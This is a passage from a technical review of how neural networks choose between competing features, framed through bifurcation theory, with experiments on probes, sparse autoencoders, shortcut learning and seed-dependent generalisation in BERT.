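A two-layer network has many more directions that can lose stability together. *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* analyses how the loss changes as a network becomes nonlinear. It replaces each hidden unit's response z with (1 − ν)z + νσ(z), where σ is a nonlinear function and ν runs from 0 to 1. The control parameter is ν rather than training time, so the results compare the loss surfaces of different networks instead of following one network as it learns.

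When a resting state persists as ν changes but loses stability in one direction, the result is generally a *transcritical* bifurcation, whose simplest equation is dx/dt = μx − κx². The resting states x = 0 and x = μ/κ cross at μ = 0 and exchange stability. If V(x) = V(−x), the bifurcation is normally a pitchfork instead. For feature choice, a predictive gap usually moves the equal state away from x = 0, so the equation must also include the constant term h.

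The reduction to one variable requires exactly one flat direction, so interchangeable hidden units prevent it when ν = 0. The network is then linear, and its output depends only on a weighted sum of the units' incoming weights. Raising the weights of one unit and lowering those of another can leave this sum unchanged. With fixed output weights, a network with m hidden units and d inputs has (m − 1)d flat directions, or 45 for ten units and five inputs.

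If the output weights are unequal, the units are no longer interchangeable, but the flat directions remain. A penalty on the squared weights gives each flat direction a small positive curvature, and increasing ν can then bring one curvature to zero before the others. In an example with ten tanh units, this happened at ν ≈ 0.72, where the smallest curvature was less than 1% of the next smallest. A model with two identical units and no penalty had a flat direction from the start.

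At the critical point, the reduced equation for the ten-unit example had a second derivative of −0.0028 and a third derivative of 0.622, so the bifurcation is close to a pitchfork. This near-symmetry comes from the tanh function, which has no curvature at zero, rather than from two equivalent features. For activations that are curved at zero, such as softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU), the paper predicts a transcritical bifurcation.

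The coefficient 0.622 comes from derivatives of the loss along a straight line, which ignores how the other directions adjust. That adjustment can only lower the coefficient, and it is larger when the other directions are nearly flat, so the calculation doesn't establish that the fork is supercritical. The author used the proof checker Lean to verify the number of flat directions and the effect of the penalty, but not this coefficient.

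The critical ν grows in proportion to the penalty and the width, so a wide enough network never reaches it. The constant of proportionality is uncertain, because one part of the paper gives about 1 and another implies about 14.

### A pitchfork inside a probe

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) derives a pitchfork for a probe attached to a network. The probe models the network's internal activity as K round clusters of equal width, each centred on a point called a prototype. It learns from the activity but doesn't affect the network. Its precision q is the inverse of the clusters' variance, so a higher q means narrower clusters.

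The symmetric state has all the prototypes at the average activity. Along a direction in which the activity has variance σ², the curvature of the probe's loss for moving the prototypes apart is

(q/K)(1 − qσ²).

It first becomes negative in the direction of greatest variance, σ²max, when q passes the *critical precision* qc = 1/σ²max. The prototypes can then separate because the assumed clusters are narrower than the spread of the activity. Yang gives the equation for their separation ε as

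dε/dt = (q − qc)ε − aε³ + noise,

with a positive. As the network learns, its activity usually spreads out and qc falls, while the probe raises q. The paper proves that the two must cross at some point if q eventually stays above a fixed level and qc below it.

This pitchfork describes which prototype moves to which side of the data, not which of two features the network uses to predict a label. Exchanging the prototypes leaves the probe's loss unchanged for any data, so a difference in how well the two features predict the label can't favor either branch. The equation therefore doesn't give the probability that the network uses the more predictive feature.

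Just after q passes qc, the separation grows slowly from a very small value. When Yang raised q in a test on artificial data, the split became visible only at about 1.3 qc. When q decreased again, the prototypes merged within 4% of qc.

The delay was much longer in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 97. Such networks can fit the training examples long before they succeed on new ones, which is known as grokking. With weight decay of 1.0, q passed qc at about step 37, but the network began to answer new examples correctly only at about step 8,900. With weight decay of 0.1, reaching that point took about 147,000 steps. Without weight decay, q still passed qc at about step 36, but none of the three runs succeeded on new examples within 50,000 steps.

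Yang interprets the plateau as a slow escape, driven by weight decay, from an unstable state. Slow growth just past the critical point can't explain the plateau alone, because q was then about 20 times qc, where the pitchfork equation predicts faster growth. Yang fits the escape time with a power law in weight decay, and presents the fit as an empirical result, not a prediction of the theory. q also crossed qc in the runs that never succeeded, so the crossing alone doesn't predict whether a network will generalise.

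### Early signs of what a unit will become

The name "feature lottery" comes from experiments with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to represent another network's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. Yang trained them on layer 6 of the language model Pythia-160M, which stayed fixed. The main version had 2,048 units, called atoms, and 64 of them could be active for each token. It trained for 20,000 steps.

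Purity measured what an atom had learned. It is the share of the atom's 100 most strongly activating tokens that belong to the most common part of speech among them, such as noun. Random tokens have a purity of about 0.22. The table shows the rank correlation between the atoms' purity at each step and their purity at the end of training.

| Training step | Rank correlation with final purity |
|---|---|
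| 46 | 0.03 |
| 178 | 0.06 |
| 261 | 0.16 |
| 464 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 |

Yang places the start of the split at step 261, where a measure of clustering peaks. The tenth of atoms with the highest purity at step 1,000, 5% of the way through training, reached an average final purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the tenth with the lowest. Both figures are averages over three seeds. The correlation between early and final purity stayed between 0.26 and 0.41 for collections of 256 to 8,192 atoms, and it remained when atoms were grouped by how common their tokens were.

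Early purity is therefore a useful predictor, but a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in final rank. In one seed, the average final purity of all active atoms was 0.58, compared with 0.80 for the top tenth.

A gradual process without a bifurcation could also make atoms increasingly resemble their final state. But the timing gives the bifurcation account some support, because in a second type of sparse autoencoder, clustering peaked later, at step 383, and the atoms' activity patterns began to settle at about that step.

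The lottery involves comparing atoms within one run, but studying feature choice also requires comparing runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders with different seeds on the same GPT-2 activity. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Many features recurred in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

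The features that rarely recurred still spanned much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds often produce different sets of directions within one shared region. This is more like the case of two identical features in the path model, where any division of the weight is equally good, than a fork with two separate outcomes.

### More than two candidates

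With two equal candidates, putting the first ahead is the mirror image of putting the second ahead. With three, one candidate ahead of two is not the mirror image of one candidate behind two. The squared term can therefore survive even when all three are exactly equivalent. Along the direction in which one gains and the other two lose equally, a simple equation is

dx/dt = r x + b x² − x³.

If b is 0.2, a stable state with one candidate ahead appears when r rises past −0.01. When r reaches zero, the equal state loses stability and the system jumps to x = 0.2. If b is negative, the jump goes the other way, so the system keeps two candidates and reduces its use of the third.

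Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Equivariant Bifurcation, Quadratic Equivariants, and Symmetry Breaking*, analyse this problem for any number of interchangeable candidates. With three or more, all the states that branch off at the critical point are generically unstable, so the system has to move to a stable state further away. They were motivated by the hidden units of shallow networks rather than features of the data, but their theorem depends only on the symmetry.

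The same problem can arise in Yang's probe, which had ten prototypes in the experiments on trained image networks and transformers. The third-order term in the expansion of the probe's loss is proportional to the skewness of the activity along its widest direction times the sum of the prototypes' cubed displacements. This term vanishes for two prototypes or symmetric data, but with three or more prototypes and skewed data it adds a squared term to the equation for ε, so the first split need not be a supercritical pitchfork.

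With more than two candidates, small differences between them break the diagram into many more pieces. Arjevani and Field construct the simplest possible broken diagram for k candidates. For three candidates, it has two folds and two unbroken curves of resting states, some of which may be unstable. For five, it has 10 folds and 6 unbroken curves, and for 17, it has 52,666 folds and 12,870 unbroken curves. Their definition starts at k = 3, but setting k = 2 in the formula for these counts gives one fold and one unbroken curve, as in the tilted pitchfork.

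## What experiments show about which feature wins

The formulas in the earlier sections predict the share of random starts that end with each feature. Checking them requires training the same network from many random starts and recording which feature each run uses. The tilt outweighs the differences between starts if every run uses the same feature, and is similar in size to them if the runs divide. Most of the experiments below had other purposes, and several involved only 3 to 10 networks per setting, with the results published as averages.

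### A consistent winner

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen drew images of objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some of their training sets, two of these properties always went together. If every triangle was red, for example, a network could recognise the class equally well from the shape or the colour. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. To see which features a trained network represented, they fitted a linear classifier, called a decoder, to its internal activity.

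In both types of network, colour was always much easier to decode than shape, and shape was always much easier to decode than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks.

In AlexNet, the losing feature was sometimes harder to decode after training than before. The same networks also lost information about features unrelated to the label, so this drop doesn't by itself show that the winning feature suppressed the losing one.

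Hermann and Lampinen also tried pairs in which one feature predicted the label perfectly and the other only partly. As the weaker feature's correlation with the label rose, its decodability stayed about the same until the correlation became very high. The two-path linear model gives a similar result without a bifurcation. If feature 1 always equals the label, then s1 = 1 and the correlation ρ between the features equals s2. Once the network has learned feature 1, the remaining push on feature 2 is s2 − ρ = 0, whatever s2 is.

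The image experiments provide little evidence about the role of chance, because the networks all started from the same initial weights. The five runs in each setting differed in how the researchers divided the images into training and validation sets. Even with new weights each time, five matching runs would be weak evidence, because a feature that wins only 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of winning five runs in a row. A feature that wins 74% of the time has about the same chance of winning ten in a row, as does one that wins 86% of the time of winning 20 in a row.

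### Ease of extraction as a second tilt

The order in the untrained networks suggests that some features have a head start in every run. Suppose the starting value of x has mean m instead of zero. With r fixed and positive, the selection probability becomes

P = Φ( (m + h/r)/σ0 ),

so a shared head start has the same effect as an extra tilt of rm. If it favours the less predictive feature, it can cancel the predictive advantage or reverse it.

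A difference in learning speed or scale adds to the relative gap, as the previous section showed. In the two-layer race, let k1/k2 be the ratio of the two learning speeds, including any difference in scale, and let C be the first feature's average head start as a ratio of amplitudes. For small differences, the first feature arrives first when

[δ/s + ln(k1/k2)] ln(1/α) + ln C > ln(|w2|/|w1|),

where w1 and w2 are now the starting amplitudes without the shared head start. This follows from the earlier race condition. The balance between speed and strength is the same at every starting scale, but a head start matters less as the scale shrinks. With a 5% gap, a head start of 26% for the second feature cancels the predictive advantage at α = 0.01 but not at α = 10^(−6), where the longer wait lets the better feature overcome a head start of up to a factor of two. Shrinking the starting weights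 could therefore show which kind of ease is responsible for a preference.

Another experiment in *What shapes feature representations?* tested ease against reliability. Each input had 32 bits: the first 16 carried a feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried one that requires combining bits nonlinearly. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network already relied more on the easier feature when it matched the label only 80% of the time. The harder feature's strength was then 0.8 and the easier one's was 0.6, so the easier feature won despite a relative gap of 29%.

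The individual bits of the harder feature have no correlation with the label, so at small weights the network can't learn it at the same kind of exponential rate as a linear feature. The difference between the two features therefore isn't the small tilt that the normal form describes. The results are averages over five runs, so they don't show whether the runs agreed.

Hermann and colleagues later varied reliability and ease separately. For each example, they generated one number per feature and placed each number along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. Multiplying one number by a constant made that feature larger without changing how well it predicted the label. In every experiment, the core feature was right 90% of the time. The shortcut was no more reliable than the core feature but was larger, in some experiments 64 times larger.

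They trained an eight-layer ReLU network ten times per setting and measured how much more it relied on the shortcut than the best linear classifier would. The comparison matters because the best classifier also uses the shortcut. With the correlation used in the data, and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time, that classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut, after adjusting for the features' sizes.

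When the two features were equally reliable, the networks relied more on the larger one. They also relied more on a less reliable feature if it was large enough. Linear networks stayed close to the best classifier, but networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units were biased toward the larger feature, and adding layers increased the bias.

The linear result agrees with the path model under squared loss, where a feature's size affects only how fast it is learned. Nonlinear networks kept preferring the larger feature until training stopped. This doesn't require a pitchfork bifurcation, because a tilt that changes the final state for every seed would produce the same average preference.

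Their theory describes a tilt of this kind. It treats a very wide two-layer network as a method that compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. Let a be a feature's size and μ the distance of its class average from zero, measured in units of the feature's spread within a class. A ReLU network is then more sensitive to feature 1 when

a1μ1 > a2μ2.

For labels of +1 and −1, aμ is the covariance between feature and label. This covariance also sets a feature's initial growth rate in the two-path model, so both models have the same tipping point. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the less reliable feature must be about 24% larger than the other to reach the tipping point.

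The proof assumes that the examples in each class lie close together and replaces the ReLU similarity measure with a simpler approximation. The sensitivities first differ only in a ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but not a useful estimate of its size. The similarity measure is also the same for every seed, so chance plays no role in the outcome.

Near the tipping point, the two tilts cancel, so differences between initializations should matter most. But we can't tell from the published averages whether some runs there chose one feature and some the other.

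Networks trained on photographs show a similar trade-off. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell water birds from land birds in images where the background also predicted the class. The bird matched the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. Networks relied more on the bird when it filled more of the image, or when the researchers removed patches or colour from the background. They trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change, but plotted accuracy, not how many runs followed each feature.

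How easily a network learns a feature can be difficult to measure independently of how reliably the feature predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied the correlation between a shortcut and the correct label, which it calls "predictability", and found that the shortcut's measured availability rose with it. Adding such a measure to the predictive gap would count part of the same advantage twice. The measure also can't detect a shortcut that the network learns later than another shortcut.

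### How the amount of data changes the winner

A harder feature may become worth learning only when there is enough data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat this as a problem of describing the training labels in as few bits as possible. A description has two parts: the model, and the information needed to correct the model's predictions. For N examples, its expected length is

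model cost + N × (cost per label).

The model description has a fixed length, while the encoded labels take more bits as the data grows. Suppose a harder but better feature adds ΔL bits to the model description and saves g bits per label. The shortest total description uses that feature once the number of labels, N, exceeds ΔL/g.

In the formula, the switching point depends strongly on the predictive gap. Replacing a feature that is right 85% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time saves 0.14 bits per label. If a model that uses the better feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the savings make up for those bits after about 7,100 examples. If the worse feature is right 89% of the time, the saving falls to 0.03 bits per label and the switch takes about 32,000 examples. If both models take the same number of bits to describe, the better feature gives the shorter expected description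 at every N. This is consistent with Paren's bit-string networks, which learned to use the better feature once they had enough training data.

Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to decide whether a coloured handwritten digit was at least 5. In one task, the digit's shape always predicted the correct answer, while its colour did so 75% of the time but was easier to learn. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more.

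In a second task, shape gave the correct label 85% of the time, and each image had a column of pixels showing one of 100 random patterns. Red indicated a large digit for half of the patterns, and green did for the rest. A network that memorised the patterns could interpret the colour correctly and do better than one that used shape. With more data, networks moved from using shape to the more complicated rule that combined pattern and colour.

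Marty and colleagues varied the reliability and complexity of the features and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted switching points and those of trained networks. They estimated a feature's model cost by training networks on that feature alone with increasing amounts of data and adding up the excess errors. Learning curves for separate features can therefore predict which one a network prefers when both are present, but this method doesn't predict those curves from the initial weights.

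The networks changed gradually from one feature to the other. The theory had predicted a sudden switch, but it considered only models that use one kind of feature at a time. The researchers averaged ten runs for data sets of up to 500 examples and three for larger ones, with a different seed and random subset of the data for each run. The average could have changed gradually because each run used a mixture of the features, or because each run used one feature and the proportion of runs using each one changed.

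The stopping rule may also contribute to the shift. Training stopped after three passes through the data without sufficient improvement. With batches of 64, three passes take 24 steps for 500 examples and about 2,300 steps for 50,000, so networks with less data have fewer steps to escape a plateau. A slowly growing feature could therefore lose even if the network would have learned it with more training on the same examples. The estimates of model cost would include the same effect if those networks used the same stopping rule, so the agreement between prediction and experiment doesn't rule out this explanation.

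With a small data set, chance can also make the worse feature look better. The measured gap between two features varies between samples with a standard deviation of √(V/N), where V is the variance used to calculate batch noise and N is the number of examples. For the square and the circle, V is 0.87 and the true gap is 0.1. With 256 examples, the circle has the higher measured correlation with the label in about 4% of samples. If an experimenter draws new data for every run, some of the disagreement between runs may come from different tilts rather than different initial weights.

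### Runs that disagree

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. They made 100 versions by training it further on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. This was enough runs to reveal large differences between the versions.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test examples. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence contains the same words as the first but doesn't follow from it. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

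A model that treats shared words as evidence that one sentence follows from the other will fail this test, while one that uses sentence structure can pass. Models that behaved very differently on this harder test scored within 1.2 percentage points of each other on the ordinary examples, so the two rules must give similar accuracy on those. But the experiment didn't set or measure the predictive gap between the rules, so it provides no value of δ for the formulas. Even the best model got a third of the harder examples wrong, so none applied the structural rule reliably.

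The models in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) differed only in the random initial weights of the final classifier and in the random batches used for training. Small differences at the start, or noise during training, were therefore enough to change how a model generalised. The experiment varied both together, so it can't separate their effects.

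The same paper divides the 100 models into a group that used sentence structure with some success and a group that relied on word overlap and failed badly. It cites Juneja and colleagues (2022), who found almost the same two groups by examining the loss at weights between those of different models. They could move between the weights of models in the same group without crossing a high barrier in the loss, but such a barrier separated the two groups.

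Two networks can use the same features even when a barrier separates them. In the two-layer path model, for example, weights of +√s and −√s compute the same function but lie in separate valleys. But here, networks in different valleys also behaved differently, and all the models started from the same pretrained weights. This is good evidence that the networks settled into two distinct kinds of solution.

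### Changing which neuron learns a feature

The experiments above used random starting conditions. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) instead changed one property of the initial weights while keeping the network's initial output exactly the same.

In a two-layer ReLU network, each neuron has input weights and an output weight. Doubling the output weight and halving the input weights leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged but changes how the neuron learns. The direction of the input weights determines which feature the neuron responds to, and it turns at a rate proportional to the output weight divided by the length of the input weights. A neuron with a large output weight and small input weights therefore turns towards a new feature quickly.

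For each neuron, let D be the square of the output weight minus the squared length of the input weights. Gradient flow keeps D constant. Suppose two neurons both have contributions of size 0.2, but one has D = +32 and the other D = −32. Given the same errors, the first neuron's input weights change direction about 25,600 times as fast as the second's, although the two contributions grow or shrink at the same rate.

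In the simplest experiment, Wang gave eight neurons the same initial direction and contribution and trained them to reproduce the output of a single target neuron. When all eight had the same D, they shared the feature equally. When one had D = +32 and the other seven had D = −32, the neuron with the positive D learned the feature alone and the contributions of the others vanished. Both networks ended with the same output. Wang proved this result for Gaussian inputs, a sufficiently large D and a starting direction within 60° of the target.

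The early advantage lasts because the fast neuron removes the error that the other neurons would have learned from. In this respect the neurons behave like competing features, though they compete to represent the same feature.

A second experiment had two target features, with coefficients of 1 and 0.8, and eight neurons with different initial directions. Two neurons had a positive D and the other six had a negative one. In each of 20 seeds, Wang kept the initial directions and contributions fixed and changed only which two neurons had a positive D.

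| Neurons with positive D | D = 16 | D = 32 | D = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One near each feature, first choice | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| One near each feature, second choice | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Both nearer the first feature | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The table gives the number of seeds in which the two chosen neurons learned one feature each and the other contributions almost vanished. In every seed, moving the positive D to different neurons changed which neurons learned the features. When both chosen neurons started nearer the first feature, the result depended on the seed, and in some runs other neurons kept part of the second feature.

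Wang's result is direct evidence that a property of the initial weights can decide a competition during training. But the target required both features, so the competition was over which neuron learned a feature, not which feature the network adopted.

The path model shows when the same change could affect the choice of feature. For a linear path with weights a and b and imbalance D = a² − b²,

dβ/dt = √(D² + 4β²) (s − β).

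If D is large, this is approximately |D|(s − β), the equation for a one-layer network with speed |D|. A path with |D| = 20 then takes half as long to learn half of its feature as a path with |D| = 10, almost regardless of the features' strengths. If each path can use only one feature, the relative scale of its weights therefore acts as a difference in ease. Under squared loss, it changes which feature is learned first but not the final weights.

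### The missing curve

No published experiment appears to plot the share of randomly initialized networks that adopt the better feature against the predictive gap. The table shows why the experiments above can't supply this curve.

| Experiment | Runs per setting | What differed between runs | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What shapes feature representations?*, images | 5 | Division of the images | Averages |
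| Hermann and colleagues, vectors | 10 | Initial weights | Averages |
| Marty and colleagues | 10 or 3 | Training examples and seed | Averages |
| McCoy and colleagues | 100 | Classifier weights and batches | Range of accuracies |
| Wang, two features | 20 | Initial directions and contributions | Number of successes |

Testing the predictions would require many more runs at each gap. At a 5% gap and a starting scale of 0.01, the earlier two-layer predictions were 57% for one hidden unit per path and 99% for 100 units, and 10 or 20 runs could usually tell these apart. But an 80% chance of detecting that 57% differs from an even split would take about 370 runs. For three-layer chains, where the prediction is 51.6%, it would take about 7,700.

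The shape of the curve is also hard to identify. The formula for a normally distributed start and the arctangent formula for the race both give nearly straight lines at small gaps. If those lines have the same slope, the curves stay close at larger gaps, with the normal formula giving 98% where the arctangent formula gives 95%. Distinguishing them would take over 300 runs. Changing the starting scale would be more informative, because it should move the curve for two-layer paths but not the curve for deeper separate chains.

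If one feature were easier to learn than the other, the curve would shift sideways. The runs would then divide equally at the gap in predictiveness that offsets the difference in ease, instead of at zero, and that gap would measure the difference in ease. An experimenter who tested only equally predictive features could find the same winner in every run and miss a range of gaps where the seed decides.

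### Two peaks without a pitchfork

If half the runs score near 0% on a test and the other half near 100%, a plot of the scores has two peaks. A pitchfork bifurcation can produce this pattern, but so can several simpler processes.

The two peaks in test scores may appear only because the test records the sign of the output and ignores its size. Suppose a network's output is β1x1 + β2x2, where each feature is +1 or −1. When the features disagree, the sign of the output follows whichever has the larger weight, even if the weights are 0.51 and 0.49. With two features that are exact copies in training and 100 hidden units per path, each feature receives between 40% and 60% of the total weight in about 95% of runs, so the weights have a single peak around an equal split. But on test examples where the features disagree, each run always follows its more heavily weighted feature, so half the runs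 score 0% and half score 100%. Measuring the size of the outputs as well as their sign would show whether a network relies mostly on one feature or weights both almost equally.

Random delays can also produce two peaks, even with only one feature. In a three-layer chain learning a feature of strength 0.7 from starting weights of typical size 0.01, half the runs learn the feature before about t = 212. Because each run learns it abruptly, fewer than 1% are partway through at that time. A test then would show one group that has learned the feature and another that hasn't, but all the runs would learn it if training continued. Competition between correlated features can similarly leave runs favoring different features for a long time before they reach the same mixture.

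Even when two outcomes are permanent, they don't have to come from a pitchfork. In three-layer chains with weight decay, for example, the one-feature states are stable before the equal state becomes unstable, so the number of peaks in the distribution of outcomes doesn't show how the outcomes are connected.

The BERT models' results form two peaks, and the two groups of models also lie in separate valleys of the loss landscape. The separate valleys make it less likely that a misleading test or a simple delay explains the two peaks. But this evidence doesn't show that the valleys formed when a state using both rules equally became unstable. Testing for this would require finding such a state, pushing copies of the network slightly towards each rule, and measuring whether the imbalance grows or shrinks. Repeating the test at different values of a control parameter, such as weight decay, would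 show whether the growth rate passes through zero where the two outcomes separate.
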